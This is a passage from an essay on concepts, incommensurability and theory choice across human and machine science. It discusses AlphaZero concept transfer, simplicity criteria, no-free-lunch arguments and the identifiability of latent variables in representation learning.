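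To treat noises as speech, we have to suppose that the speakers have detailed beliefs and intentions, and we can hardly say what these are without interpreting their words. Imagining a chain of translators doesn't help. Suppose we can translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, and a Saturnian tells us that she can translate Plutonian. We would then have reason to wonder whether we had understood the Saturnian word for "translate".

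Davidson rejected one possible defence of alien schemes, that a scheme is whatever fits experience, even if we cannot translate it. He argued that fitting all possible experience is the same as being true, so an alien scheme would be "largely true but not translatable". But when we say what makes a foreign sentence true, we translate it, as in "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Davidson thought that we have no grasp of truth for a language apart from translation, and that this description of an alien scheme is therefore empty.

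Davidson had another argument about cases where translation only partly fails. Suppose a friend watches a ketch, a two-masted boat, sail past and calls it a handsome yawl, a similar boat with the rear mast further back. The friend may have misjudged where the mast is, or may use "yawl" for what we call a ketch. We can only interpret people by assuming that they are right about most things, which Davidson called charity. We can then attribute any remaining difference to their beliefs or to their concepts, and no principle forces the choice.

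Davidson's objection to wholly untranslatable languages is strong, but it has little force against Kuhn's later theory, which describes only local failures of translation. Davidson himself wrote that we can be clear about breakdowns in translation when they are local enough, because everything we can translate provides a background. He teased Kuhn for describing the science of the past so well in modern language. Kuhn answered that historians who do this are teaching, not translating. Their readers learn Ptolemy's "planet" as a new word, because the historians give examples of his planets, contrast them with the fixed stars and explain how astronomers expected them to move.

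Davidson and Kuhn still disagree about whether local differences lie in concepts or beliefs. Davidson could say that Ptolemy and Copernicus differed only in their beliefs about the Earth. Kuhn's view fits this case better, because someone who used "planet" for bodies that wander across the sky around the Earth could not decide that the Earth was one of them and change nothing else. With boats and floor coverings, it matters much less whether we attribute the difference to concepts or beliefs.

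### What a shared loss settles

Two fitted models that predict the same quantity can always be compared by their loss, which depends only on their predictions and the right answers. They therefore cannot be completely incommensurable.

People may still disagree about which loss to use, as Kuhn's scientists disagreed about how to weigh their values. Suppose that over 100 days forecast A is wrong by 1°C on 99 days and by 11°C on the other, while forecast B is wrong by 1.2°C every day. Their losses are

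Average error: A = 1.10, B = 1.20

Average squared error: A = 2.20, B = 1.44

A is better by the first measure and B by the second. A farmer who fears one disastrous frost would choose B, and someone deciding what to wear might choose A, though both would accept the same facts about the forecasts. A loss function can also impose its own classification. When the task is to label photographs, the correct answers are human labels, so a model that sorted the world better in some other way would score worse.

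The loss also affects how Davidson's argument applies to machines. He thought we cannot judge whether what a speaker says is true without translating it, but we can measure the accuracy of a network's predictions without understanding its internal distinctions, so "largely accurate but not translatable" is a clear description. We can also find that one of these distinctions affects the network's predictions without treating the network as a speaker with beliefs. Davidson could reply that such distinctions are not concepts, since concepts belong to creatures with a language, but this would only change what we call them.

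Two classifications are incommensurable in Kuhn's sense only if using both would give us conflicting expectations about the same things. Failing to find a human word for a network's distinction does not show this. Many of a network's internal features can be active at once, and they need not obey a no-overlap principle. If a network groups together cases that we have never grouped, we can often add a word for the group and keep our existing ones.

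Chess programs show that the evidence is mixed. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from the program's activations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but in deeper layers accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. Guessing would give 50% for a yes-or-no concept present in half the positions. The deeper layers may encode concepts that humans don't use, or they may just discard information the network no longer needs to choose a move.

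### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

If Kuhn is right that people can learn concepts they cannot translate, they should be able to learn a machine's concepts from examples. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested this with some of the world's best chess players.

They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength preferred different moves. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. For each position, the researchers compared the activations along the line it preferred, z⁺, with those along inferior lines, z⁻. They then searched for a set of weights v, with as few large entries as possible, such that

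v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Each v was a candidate concept, and v · z is the weighted sum of the activations. A v that passes this test stands for something that the preferred plan has more of at every step. The researchers reversed the inequality to look for things that a plan avoids.

Next they checked whether they could teach a candidate to another program. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the concept's test positions. They trained it on some examples of the concept and then tested it on new ones. For the concepts they report, it improved much more than when it trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They also checked for novelty by testing whether they could reconstruct v more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games.

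Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved a set of puzzles unaided, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each grandmaster received puzzles for three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept at each stage. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
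|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before studying and 47% afterwards. Their results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward so that Black would chase it away with a pawn. It then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, which later allows White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first, and two of four after studying the concept.

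Schut and colleagues could describe this concept only roughly, as using an opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, often by improving the position of one's own pieces. They warn that any description will make a new concept sound like an old one. The grandmasters learned it from examples without a definition, much as students in Kuhn's account learn the term "force".

The gains are only suggestive. The average improvement was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12 according to Schut and colleagues. But if each of the 13 concepts is treated as one result, the standard error calculated from the counts is at least 0.3. The later puzzles may also have been easier. The researchers acknowledge that studying AlphaZero's play may have encouraged the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general, and no comparison group studied its moves in unrelated positions. The experiment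 with the student program did include such a comparison, so there is better evidence that the program learned particular concepts than that the grandmasters did.

Even if the gains are real, they apply to only a small share of the concepts the method found. The teachability stage removed 97.6% of the candidates and the novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving less than 2%. An earlier version of the paper, from 2023, concluded that AlphaZero's new knowledge is not beyond human grasp. There is some evidence for this, but only for the concepts that survived, because no grandmaster saw the others.

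The 97.6% figure also does not show that this share of AlphaZero's concepts is unteachable. Schut and colleagues attribute the figure to their rule for choosing the student, which had to be an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right moves. Some of the discarded candidates may have been ideas the program learned early on, and others may have applied to only one position or been useless. The search also covered only concepts that a single set of weights can express.

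To find a concept that people cannot learn, researchers would also have to give grandmasters the discarded candidates. The best evidence would be a concept that another program learns easily from examples but that grandmasters still fail to apply after long practice. The grandmasters' failure to improve on five concepts is not evidence that people cannot learn them, since each grandmaster had only about four puzzles per concept and limited time to study.

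## Whether simplicity can break a tie

Suppose a machine and a human science describe the same subject in different terms and predict it equally well, and nobody can show that the two descriptions are the same theory in different notation. Many scientists would then choose the simpler description. That choice picks out the better one if simplicity is a sign of truth, but if simplicity is only a convenience, the two may be equally valid.

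People make two separate claims for simplicity: that simpler models predict new data better, and that simpler theories are more likely to be true.

### Simplicity and prediction

A flexible model can fit its training data at least as closely as a stiffer model of the same kind, but part of the improvement comes from matching noise that will not recur. In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike worked out how much to deduct for this. His estimate of how well a fitted model will predict new data is

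log L − k

Here L is the probability that the fitted model gives to the data, and k is the number of adjustable parameters. (Statisticians usually multiply the result by −2 and call it the Akaike information criterion, so a lower number is better.)

To see where k comes from, suppose we make n measurements, each with a random error of variance 1, and fit a polynomial with k coefficients that could match the true curve exactly. The fitted curve's squared errors add up to n − k on average, because the curve has been fitted partly to the noise. If we repeat the measurements at the same points and keep the same fitted curve, its squared errors add up to n + k on average, because it still reflects the old noise. With normally distributed errors, log L is minus half the sum of squared errors, plus a constant, so on average it is k higher for the original measurements than for the new ones.

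Suppose a straight line, with two coefficients, leaves squared errors of 19.0 in total on 20 measurements, while a fifth-degree polynomial, with six, leaves 14.6. Without the constant, which is the same for both, their scores are

Line: −9.5 − 2 = −11.5

Polynomial: −7.3 − 6 = −13.3

The line wins, although the polynomial fits more closely. To win, the polynomial would have to reduce the total by more than 8.

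The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober brought Akaike's result into the debate about simplicity in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (1994). They argued that data can support a choice of form for a curve, because it can be used to estimate how accurately that form will predict. Most earlier writers had held that data cannot show what form a curve should take, so simplicity, prior probabilities or a background theory must settle it.

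The number of parameters is a doubtful measure of simplicity. Bonk (2023), in *Functionspaces, simplicity and curve fitting*, mentions two formulas for the growth of salmon that have the same number of parameters but don't look equally simple. Parameter counts are also a poor guide to how well modern neural networks predict. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, notes that networks with far more parameters than classical theory recommends still predict new cases very well.

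However simplicity is measured, Akaike's reasoning gives no grounds for choosing between theories that make exactly the same predictions. If we leave the universe's drift velocity unspecified, Newton's theory has an extra parameter, and simply counting parameters would lower its score. But that deduction is meant to correct for overfitting, and the drift velocity can't cause overfitting because its value doesn't affect the fit to any data.

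A law such as y = ab/r² raises a similar question. According to Bonk, Sober would count the product ab as one parameter. Bonk objects that a and b may be the masses of two bodies, as in Newton's law of gravity, and that merging them just to suit a theory of model selection is arbitrary. For predicting y, Sober is right, because measurements of y can fix only the product. Bonk's objection concerns what exists, which Akaike's criterion does not measure.

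### Simplicity and truth

Simplicity can break a permanent tie only if being simpler itself makes a theory more likely to be true. Under Bayes's rule, simplicity could matter only through the probabilities we assign before seeing the data, because the data don't change the ratio between the probabilities of empirically equivalent theories. Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed in 1921 that simpler equations should start with higher probabilities.

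If we assign probabilities to infinitely many theories, we have to favour some over others. We cannot give them all the same probability above zero, because the total would exceed 1. We could list them and give the nth theory a probability of 1/2ⁿ, so that the probabilities add up to exactly 1. Under any other assignment, the probabilities must also shrink towards zero along the list. But this does not require us to put the simple theories first.

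Karl Popper objected that simpler equations are often less probable. Every straight line is also a parabola whose squared term is zero, so "the curve is a line" cannot be more probable than "the curve is a line or a parabola". Jeffreys could avoid this contradiction by comparing lines only with parabolas whose squared term is not zero, but nothing in probability theory then makes the line more probable.

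Logic does favour the shorter theory in one case, when the longer theory is the shorter one plus an extra claim. The probability that A and B are both true is never higher than the probability that A is true, so Newton's laws alone are at least as probable as Newton's laws plus the claim that the universe is at rest. This supports Stanford's advice to leave absolute velocity out of the theory, but not the further claim that absolute velocity does not exist, which needs its own reason.

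Bonk trusts simplicity for a different reason. He thinks experts judge a family of curves to be simple when it has often worked before. Every quantitative science has found linear laws, and electrical engineers use sines and cosines because these have described oscillations well. Astronomers may have kept to circles for the same reason, rather than because they thought circles were perfect. If Bonk is right, choosing the simple curve is ordinary induction from past success.

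In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton argues that a good appeal to simplicity stands in for facts about the particular subject, and that these facts vary so much that "simplicity" has no single meaning. For example, an engineer who fits a sine curve to mains current relies on the fact that generators rotate.

These accounts explain why simplicity is a good guide in familiar subjects, but they do little to help us break a permanent tie. Two theories that always make the same predictions would have had the same successes. A fact about the subject could favour one of them only if it connected that theory to something else we know, as in Laudan and Leplin's example of continental drift.

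### Whether accuracy requires complexity

Breiman thought that simpler models are usually less accurate. He called this conflict the Occam dilemma, after Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. Large collections of trees predicted better, but nobody could follow how they reached their predictions. If he was right, simplicity would seldom break a tie among the most accurate models, because simple models would usually not be among them.

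Rudin answers that the conflict generally disappears when outcomes are noisy and the data come in tables, like medical or financial records. Suppose an outcome is x + 0.1 sin(20πx) plus noise with a variance of 1, and x is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The sine term adds ten small ripples to a straight line. A model without the ripples has an expected squared error of 1.005, compared with 1 for the full formula. We would need about 3,200 test cases before that difference reached twice its standard error. Without noise, the full formula would make no errors, and almost any single case would show that the straight line was wrong.

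Rudin's general argument has the same structure. Noise leaves many models nearly tied, and when this set of models (the Rashomon set) is large, it tends to contain neighbourhoods of similar functions. If simple functions can approximate complicated ones well, some of these neighbourhoods will include a simple function. Noise also makes complicated models do worse on new data, which gives modellers a reason to start with simpler classes.

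Rudin's experience fits this argument. When she and her colleagues tried to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York, no complicated method did better than logistic regression. Because engineers could understand the simpler model, they could point out problems in the data. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, told Breiman of a similar case, in which an interpretable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman thought this case was an exception, but Rudin says such results are the norm.

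She suspects that Breiman saw a conflict partly because the simple models of his time were crude. In a linear model of reoffending, the risk has to change by the same amount with every year of age. In a slightly richer model, the risk can fall with age and then level off, and the model can still fit on a sheet of paper. Breiman's own program for building trees, CART, used rules of thumb instead of searching for the best tree, a search that computers in 1984 could hardly have done.

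Rudin limits her answer to noisy problems. Recognizing objects in photographs isn't noisy in this sense, because a photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair. Very complicated networks dominate work on images and language. Chess has no such noise either, since the rules fix the result of perfect play from every position. The argument therefore gives us no reason to expect a simple model that matches AlphaZero or the networks behind language models.

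Where one simple model exists, there may be many. Xin and colleagues counted 265,000 good trees for COMPAS, even with a penalty for each extra leaf.

### Simple in whose terms?

Goodman's word "grue" shows how judgements of simplicity can depend on language. An object is grue if somebody examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. We could extend either pattern to emeralds first examined in 2030 or later, expecting them to be green or expecting them to be grue, and therefore blue.

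"Grue" seems more complicated than "green" because its definition includes a date. But people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", which applies to blue things examined before 2030 and to green things otherwise, would need a date to define "green". They would say that it applies to grue things examined before 2030 and to bleen things otherwise.

Goodman's solution was to prefer "entrenched" words, meaning those that people have often used in successful predictions. Bonk's account of simple curves is similar. We can settle the matter by looking at emeralds in 2030, but until then we have to choose without that evidence.

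Mathematics provides an example without invented words. We can build curves from powers of x or, in a Fourier series, from sines and cosines. Between −π and π,

cos 3x = 1 − (9/2)x² + (27/8)x⁴ − (81/80)x⁶ + …

x² = π²/3 − 4 cos x + cos 2x − (4/9) cos 3x + …

The curve cos 3x is a single term in a Fourier series but an infinite sum in powers of x, and the reverse is true of x². The difference remains when the curves are only approximated. Between −π and π, a polynomial has to go up to x¹² to stay within 0.02 of cos 3x, while a Fourier series needs 200 cosines to stay that close to x² throughout.

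Bonk makes his measure of simplicity depend on which functions are taken as basic. He gives each basic function a score between 0 and 1, with 1 the simplest, and a sum can score no higher than the product of its parts' scores. If two basic functions score 0.2 and 0.1, their sum scores at most 0.02. A curve that needs infinitely many basic functions scores 0, as the sine curve does if the basic functions are powers of x. Bonk takes this to mean that powers of x are the wrong choice for describing oscillations, not that sines are complicated.

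What counts as simple depends on a learner's inductive bias, much as it depends on the choice of basic functions. Networks trained to add two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 59 learned to do it with waves, which are easy for them to combine. Most people would add the numbers and subtract 59 if the total passed 58. They would find the networks' method roundabout, but theirs would also be roundabout if judged by what networks learn readily. A machine science and a human science could each have the simpler concepts by its own standard, so appealing to simplicity would only repeat the disagreement.

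### Simplicity in bits

Computer scientists have a partial answer. They measure a theory T by the length, in bits, of the shortest program that states it. The length depends on the programming language, but Andrey Kolmogorov and others showed in the 1960s that for any two general-purpose languages A and B,

length of T in A ≤ length of T in B + c

The constant c is the length of a program, written in A, that translates from B. It is the same for every theory, so when two theories differ in length by much more than c, people who use different languages will agree about which is simpler.

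A theory's length can differ between two languages by up to c, the length of the program that translates between them, and c may be larger than the difference in length between two rival theories. Suppose a human theory takes 300 bits in our language and 800 in a machine's, a machine's theory takes 800 in ours and 300 in the machine's, and the translating program takes 600 bits in either direction. Each theory's length changes by 500 bits, which is within the limit, yet which theory is shorter depends on the language. If we halved a theory's starting probability for each extra bit, we would consider the human theory about 10¹⁵⁰ times as probable as the machine's, while someone who used the machine's language would conclude the reverse. For a large network, the translating program might have to contain much of the network itself. There is also no general method for finding the shortest program.

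More data can overcome any constant if the theories make different errors. Brown's rule for the dots took longer to state than Jones's but gave the shorter total description once there were enough dots. But if two theories make the same predictions, they have the same list of exceptions, no matter how long it grows. Like Akaike's criterion, the measure is most useful when the theories make different predictions.

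### The no-free-lunch dispute

Some philosophers have used a theorem about machine learning to argue that evidence by itself never favours one theory over another. Suppose we know whether it rained on each of the past ten days and have to forecast the next two. Those two days can turn out in four ways. Whatever we forecast, we will be right about both days in one of them, about one day in two of them, and about neither in the last. If we give the four equal weight, every forecasting method is right half the time on average, whether it extends simple patterns or breaks them. David Wolpert proved general versions of this result in the 1990s, and they became known as no-free-lunch theorems.

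Dotan (2020), in *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, argues that predictive accuracy therefore cannot favour one theory over others. We might use simplicity or scope instead, but we would have to explain why we should trust them. The theorem undermines the explanation that they lead to accurate predictions. Dotan concludes that the natural way to choose is by non-epistemic values, which are aims other than finding the truth, such as social or political ones. On this view, such values would be part of theory choice in every subject, even for reasoners without human limitations.

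The philosopher Bruce Rushing objected that the equal weights depend on how we describe the possibilities. If we describe tomorrow as either wet or dry, equal weights give "dry" a probability of one half. If we describe it as stormy, drizzly or dry, they give it one third. Using both descriptions leads to a contradiction, and choosing one is already an assumption about the weather, whereas Dotan wanted to show what follows when we assume nothing. Simplicity is hard to measure because it also depends on language, but here that dependence weakens the sceptic's case.

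Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald made the related criticism that equal weights amount to assuming that nobody can learn anything. If every sequence of wet and dry days is equally likely, the chance of rain tomorrow is one half even after a year of drought. They accept the weaker lesson that no method learns well in every possible world and each must have an inductive bias. But they distinguish a general learning rule from the class of models a user supplies to it. We can justify a rule by showing that it does well relative to whatever class it receives.

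A standard result for a class of M models shows what such a justification looks like. Suppose n training cases and all future cases come independently from the same source, and we choose the model with the fewest training errors. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, its true error rate will exceed the lowest in the class by no more than

2 × √(ln(2M/δ) / (2n))

With 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, this bound is 4.6 percentage points for 1,000 models and 12.1 for 10³⁰ models. A smaller class therefore has a stronger guarantee. But the only property of the class that affects the bound is the number of models, so 1,000 bizarre models have the same guarantee as 1,000 elegant ones, if we choose the class before seeing the data. Sterkenburg accordingly treats simplicity as a condition for a guarantee of accuracy rather than an independent sign of truth. If every model in the class is bad, the guarantee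 is only that we will probably find one of the least bad.

In his later paper, Sterkenburg also considers what remains of Dotan's argument without the equal weights. He agrees that learners need assumptions beyond the data, but thinks it is too quick to conclude that these must come from values. People can choose a class of models because what they know of the subject leads them to believe it contains accurate ones.

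He thinks values do enter the process in practice. One of his examples is a network from 1989 that learned to read handwritten digits from US postcodes. Its designers could not train it to minimise the number of mistakes directly, because their algorithm needed a loss that changes smoothly. They used squared error instead, partly for convenience. Dotan's conclusion is plausible as a description of how people build such systems, but the theorem does not prove it.

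### What theoretical virtues can do

Simplicity is one of the qualities that philosophers call theoretical virtues, along with explanatory power, scope, fruitfulness and agreement with other theories. Tulodziecki argues that these virtues would not give us a general way to break ties even if everyone accepted them as signs of truth. Serious rivals usually all have some virtues to different degrees, and, as Kuhn noted, no rule fixes how much each virtue should count. The claim that fairies cause everything is simple and unifies all of nature, but we do not think it is nearly as good as physics.

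Geologists faced this difficulty in their sixty-year dispute over whether the continents move. Continental movement fit the magnetism of old rocks better, while fixed continents fit several other geological theories of the time better. One side raised new questions in many fields but could answer few of them until late in the dispute. The other made progress on specialist problems but discouraged broader explanations. Both were fruitful in different ways, and counting virtues would not have shown which was right.

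Tulodziecki thinks virtues are more than conveniences, because science has many epistemic goals besides truth and a virtue counts when it helps scientists achieve one they are actually pursuing. Scientists have to establish this case by case. The smooth pendulum variables of Huang and colleagues seem to help in this way, because they made the motion easier to analyse. That is a good reason to prefer them to variables that jump about, even if both sets contain the same information and neither is closer to the truth.

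## Whether data can fix the concepts a model learns

When Chen and colleagues retrained their network on the double pendulum, it learned a different set of four variables, and simplicity is a poor guide to which set is right. Statisticians have studied a more tractable version of this problem. They suppose that a few hidden variables produced the data and ask whether a learner with unlimited data could recover them. The answer depends on what else the learner may assume.

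### Variables behind the data

In a hidden-variable model, a mixing function turns quantities we don't observe into the ones we do. If two people talk at once in a room with two microphones, their voices are the hidden variables and each recording is a mixture of them. For a picture of a shape, the hidden variables might be the shape's size and brightness, which determine the value of every pixel. The learner receives only the recordings or pictures and has to work out both the hidden variables and the mixing function.

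*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) uses a simulated coin to show how a latent-variable model can fail to be identifiable. A computer draws a number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The probability of heads depends only on μ/σ. It is 84% whether the mean and standard deviation are both 1 or both 2, so no number of tosses could distinguish the two cases. This does little harm, because doubling both values only changes the units of the hidden number.

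A more serious failure occurs with two hidden variables, z₁ and z₂. Suppose they are independent and Gaussian, each with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. We can rotate them by 45 degrees to get two others:

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Both u and v have mean zero and variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0. The joint density of z₁ and z₂ depends only on z₁² + z₂², which equals u² + v², so u and v are also independent Gaussian variables. If z₁ and z₂ produce the data through one mixing function, u and v produce the same data through another.

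If z₁ is a shape's size and z₂ its brightness, u is high for shapes that are large and bright, and v is high for shapes that are large and dim. One learner could describe the pictures by size and brightness and another by u and v, and they would agree on the probability of every picture. The same is true for any other angle of rotation. More pictures would not distinguish the learners, so this is one of the causes of multiplicity that Parikh calls structural. u is a different quantity from either size or brightness, whereas swapping two units of a network only relabels them.

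### Why the bell shape matters

Suppose instead that z₁ and z₂ are independent but each is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. Their possible values fill a square, and those of u and v fill the same square rotated by 45 degrees. If u takes its largest value, √2, then v must be 0, but if u is 0, v can be anything from −√2 to √2. So u and v are not independent, and a learner who assumes that the hidden variables are independent can reject them.

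A short calculation shows that, among smooth densities, only Gaussian ones allow the tie. Let ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ be the logarithms of the densities of z₁ and z₂. The log density of u and v together is

ℓ₁((u + v)/√2) + ℓ₂((u − v)/√2)

If u and v are independent, this must be a function of u plus a function of v, so differentiating once by u and once by v gives zero:

½ℓ₁″(z₁) − ½ℓ₂″(z₂) = 0

Since z₁ and z₂ can vary separately, both second derivatives must equal the same constant. The log densities are then quadratic, so both variables are Gaussian.

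Hyvärinen and colleagues give a proof for any number of variables. They assume that the mixing is linear, meaning each recording is a weighted sum of the voices, and that there are as many recordings as voices and no noise. If the hidden variables are independent and at most one is Gaussian, unlimited data determine them up to their order and scale. We can separate the voices, but we can't tell which is the "first" or how loud each originally was.

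Independent component analysis (ICA) is the standard way to do this. A sum of independent variables usually has a distribution closer to a Gaussian (a bell curve) than the variables themselves do. For example, the sum of the two evenly spread variables has a triangular distribution. ICA therefore looks for the weighted sums of the recordings that are least Gaussian, which are the separate voices.

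### The failure for nonlinear mixing

Few real mixing functions are linear. Doubling a shape's size, for instance, doesn't double every pixel's value. In 1999 Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed that the independence of the hidden variables is no longer enough to identify them if the mixing can be any smooth, invertible function and the observations are separate draws from one distribution. Their proof extends a construction that Georges Darmois published in the early 1950s.

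For people's heights and weights, the construction replaces each person's weight with a percentile, the share of people of the same height who weigh no more. At every height, this percentile is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so it is independent of height. Height and the percentile together also determine weight, so they are a possible pair of independent hidden variables behind the data.

But we could have kept weight and replaced height with a percentile, which gives a different solution, as *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out. We could also have started from a combination of the two, such as their sum. Requiring non-Gaussian variables does not help, because we can stretch each variable to give it any distribution we like.

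Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a related theorem about two or more independent hidden variables z with a probability density. Infinitely many invertible functions f turn z into new variables f(z) with exactly the same distribution, even though each new variable depends on all the old ones almost everywhere.

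One such function follows from the Gaussian example. It converts each hidden variable to its percentile and then to the standard Gaussian value at that percentile, rotates the pair by 45 degrees, and reverses the conversions. If size and brightness are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, a shape with size 0.9 and brightness 0.5 gets the new values 0.82 and 0.82. Reducing its size to 0.5 without changing its brightness lowers both new values to 0.5. A network that separates size from brightness therefore mixes up the new variables, and no one can tell from the pictures which pair produced them.

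Because f is invertible, we can translate between the two pairs without losing information. If we claim only that two numbers describe each picture, the two descriptions are the same theory in different notations. They become rival theories when we add that the variables in one pair have separate causes, so that either variable can change while the other stays the same.

The theorem applies to arbitrary data. Locatello and colleagues accept that real processes may have structure that a learner could exploit if its inductive bias suits the process.

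### An experiment with 12,000 networks

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether existing methods had a suitable bias. They compared six variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture into a few numbers (here ten) and reconstructs the picture from them. Each variant used a different penalty to encourage the network to separate the factors behind the pictures. They trained more than 12,000 networks, using seven data sets, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds for each combination. They knew the true factors, such as an object's shape and position, and scored each network by how well its learned numbers separated those factors.

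On average, the choice of method accounted for 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together accounted for 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A run with poor settings and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with good settings and an unlucky seed. Quantities that a researcher could calculate without knowing the true factors, such as the reconstruction error, did not reliably predict the scores.

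Good settings were also hard to transfer. Locatello and colleagues chose settings with one random seed and tried them with another. The resulting network matched or beat a randomly chosen one 80.7% of the time when the data set and score stayed the same, and 54.9% of the time when both changed.

These results don't follow from the theorem, since all six methods have biases that could have happened to suit the data. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) reports that every score used to check whether a network has recovered the true variables fails in at least one common setting. But even with perfect scores, a researcher could not have picked out the successful networks without the true factors.

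### What makes the variables recoverable

Data from a second environment can break the Gaussian tie. Suppose the mixing stays the same, but the variance of z₁ rises from 1 to 4 while that of z₂ stays at 1. Then u and v each have a variance of 2.5, and their covariance is 1.5, so their correlation is 0.6. Only z₁ and z₂ are independent in both environments, so a learner who assumes independence in each can reject every other rotation. If both variances had risen to 4, the tie would have remained.

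In *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) extend this approach to nonlinear mixing. They pair each observation with side information, such as when it was recorded, and train a network to distinguish the true pairs from pairs with shuffled side information. The network can recover the hidden variables if their distributions vary with the side information in enough different ways.

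The order of observations in time can also help. If two voices are independent, what one speaker says now is independent of what the other said a moment ago. Darmois's percentiles guarantee independence only at a single moment, so requiring independence across time can exclude them.

With data from interventions, researchers can let the hidden variables influence one another instead of assuming they are independent. A perfect intervention cuts a variable off from its usual causes, while an imperfect one only changes how the variable responds to them. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) shows that researchers can recover both the variables and the graph of which causes which from perfect interventions, but only a partial causal order from imperfect ones.

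Another approach is to restrict the mixing. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that two hidden variables can be recovered up to a rotation if the mixing preserves angles. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, assume that the mixing nearly preserves distances. For example, when a white square moves across a black background, each small shift changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is. Distances between pictures then determine the hidden variables up to a rotation, which ICA can remove if the variables are independent and non-Gaussian.

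| Assumptions, in brief | What unlimited data recover | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Linear mixing of independent variables, at most one Gaussian | The variables | Their order, scale and sign |
| Nonlinear mixing of independent, non-Gaussian variables that depend on their own past | The variables | Their order, and a steadily rising or falling rescaling of each |
| Nonlinear mixing, with distributions that vary enough between known time segments or environments | A function of each variable | Their order, and sometimes more (the simplest models recover only squares, so signs are lost) |
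| Nonlinear mixing, linear causal relations, perfect interventions on single variables | The variables and their causal graph | Their order and scale |
| The same, with imperfect interventions | A partial causal order | The variables and the full graph |
| Mixing that nearly preserves distances, with independent, non-Gaussian variables | The variables, approximately | Their order and sign |

The guarantees are weaker with limited data. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that the main results on side information give users no guidance on how many observations they need.

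Nelson and colleagues tested their approach on four sets of pictures with known factors. Applying ICA to the numbers a plain autoencoder learned raised the average score for separating the factors from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the best specialised method. However, they used the true factors to choose the settings, so the result shows that the approach can find good solutions, but not how to recognise one when the factors are unknown.

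### Whether equal outputs require equal representations

Many networks predict an answer, such as a label or the next word, instead of modelling how hidden variables produced the data. The last layer of such a network turns an input x into a list of numbers f(x), called its embedding. Each possible answer y also has a list, g(y). The network multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to get a number called a logit. An answer with a higher logit is more probable. We can rotate or stretch all the embeddings without changing any logit if we adjust the answers' lists to compensate.

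*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) starts from a theorem about networks with identical outputs. If two networks give every answer the same probability for every input, and their vectors use every available dimension, then their embeddings can differ only by an invertible linear map. The theorem covers only the last layer. It also requires the networks to match on the probability of every answer, so the embeddings of networks that agree only on the most likely answer may not be related in this way.

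Separately trained networks almost never produce exactly the same probabilities, and Nielsen and colleagues proved that a near match guarantees much less than an exact one. They measured the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how much higher one network's average log loss would be than the other's if the other's probabilities were correct. They could make this divergence as small as they liked and still construct two networks whose embeddings no linear map would bring close together.

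In their construction, the answers sit around a circle in a different order in each network. Each input stays near its most probable answer, but that answer's neighbours differ between networks. Lengthening the answers' vectors makes each network nearly certain of its top answer, so the neighbours hardly affect the probabilities. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the divergence between the networks' probabilities fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the similarity of their embeddings stayed at about 0.001, on a scale where 1 is a perfect linear match. So although an exact tie in probabilities fixes these embeddings up to a linear map, a Rashomon set with any tolerance above zero can contain networks whose embeddings are unrelated.

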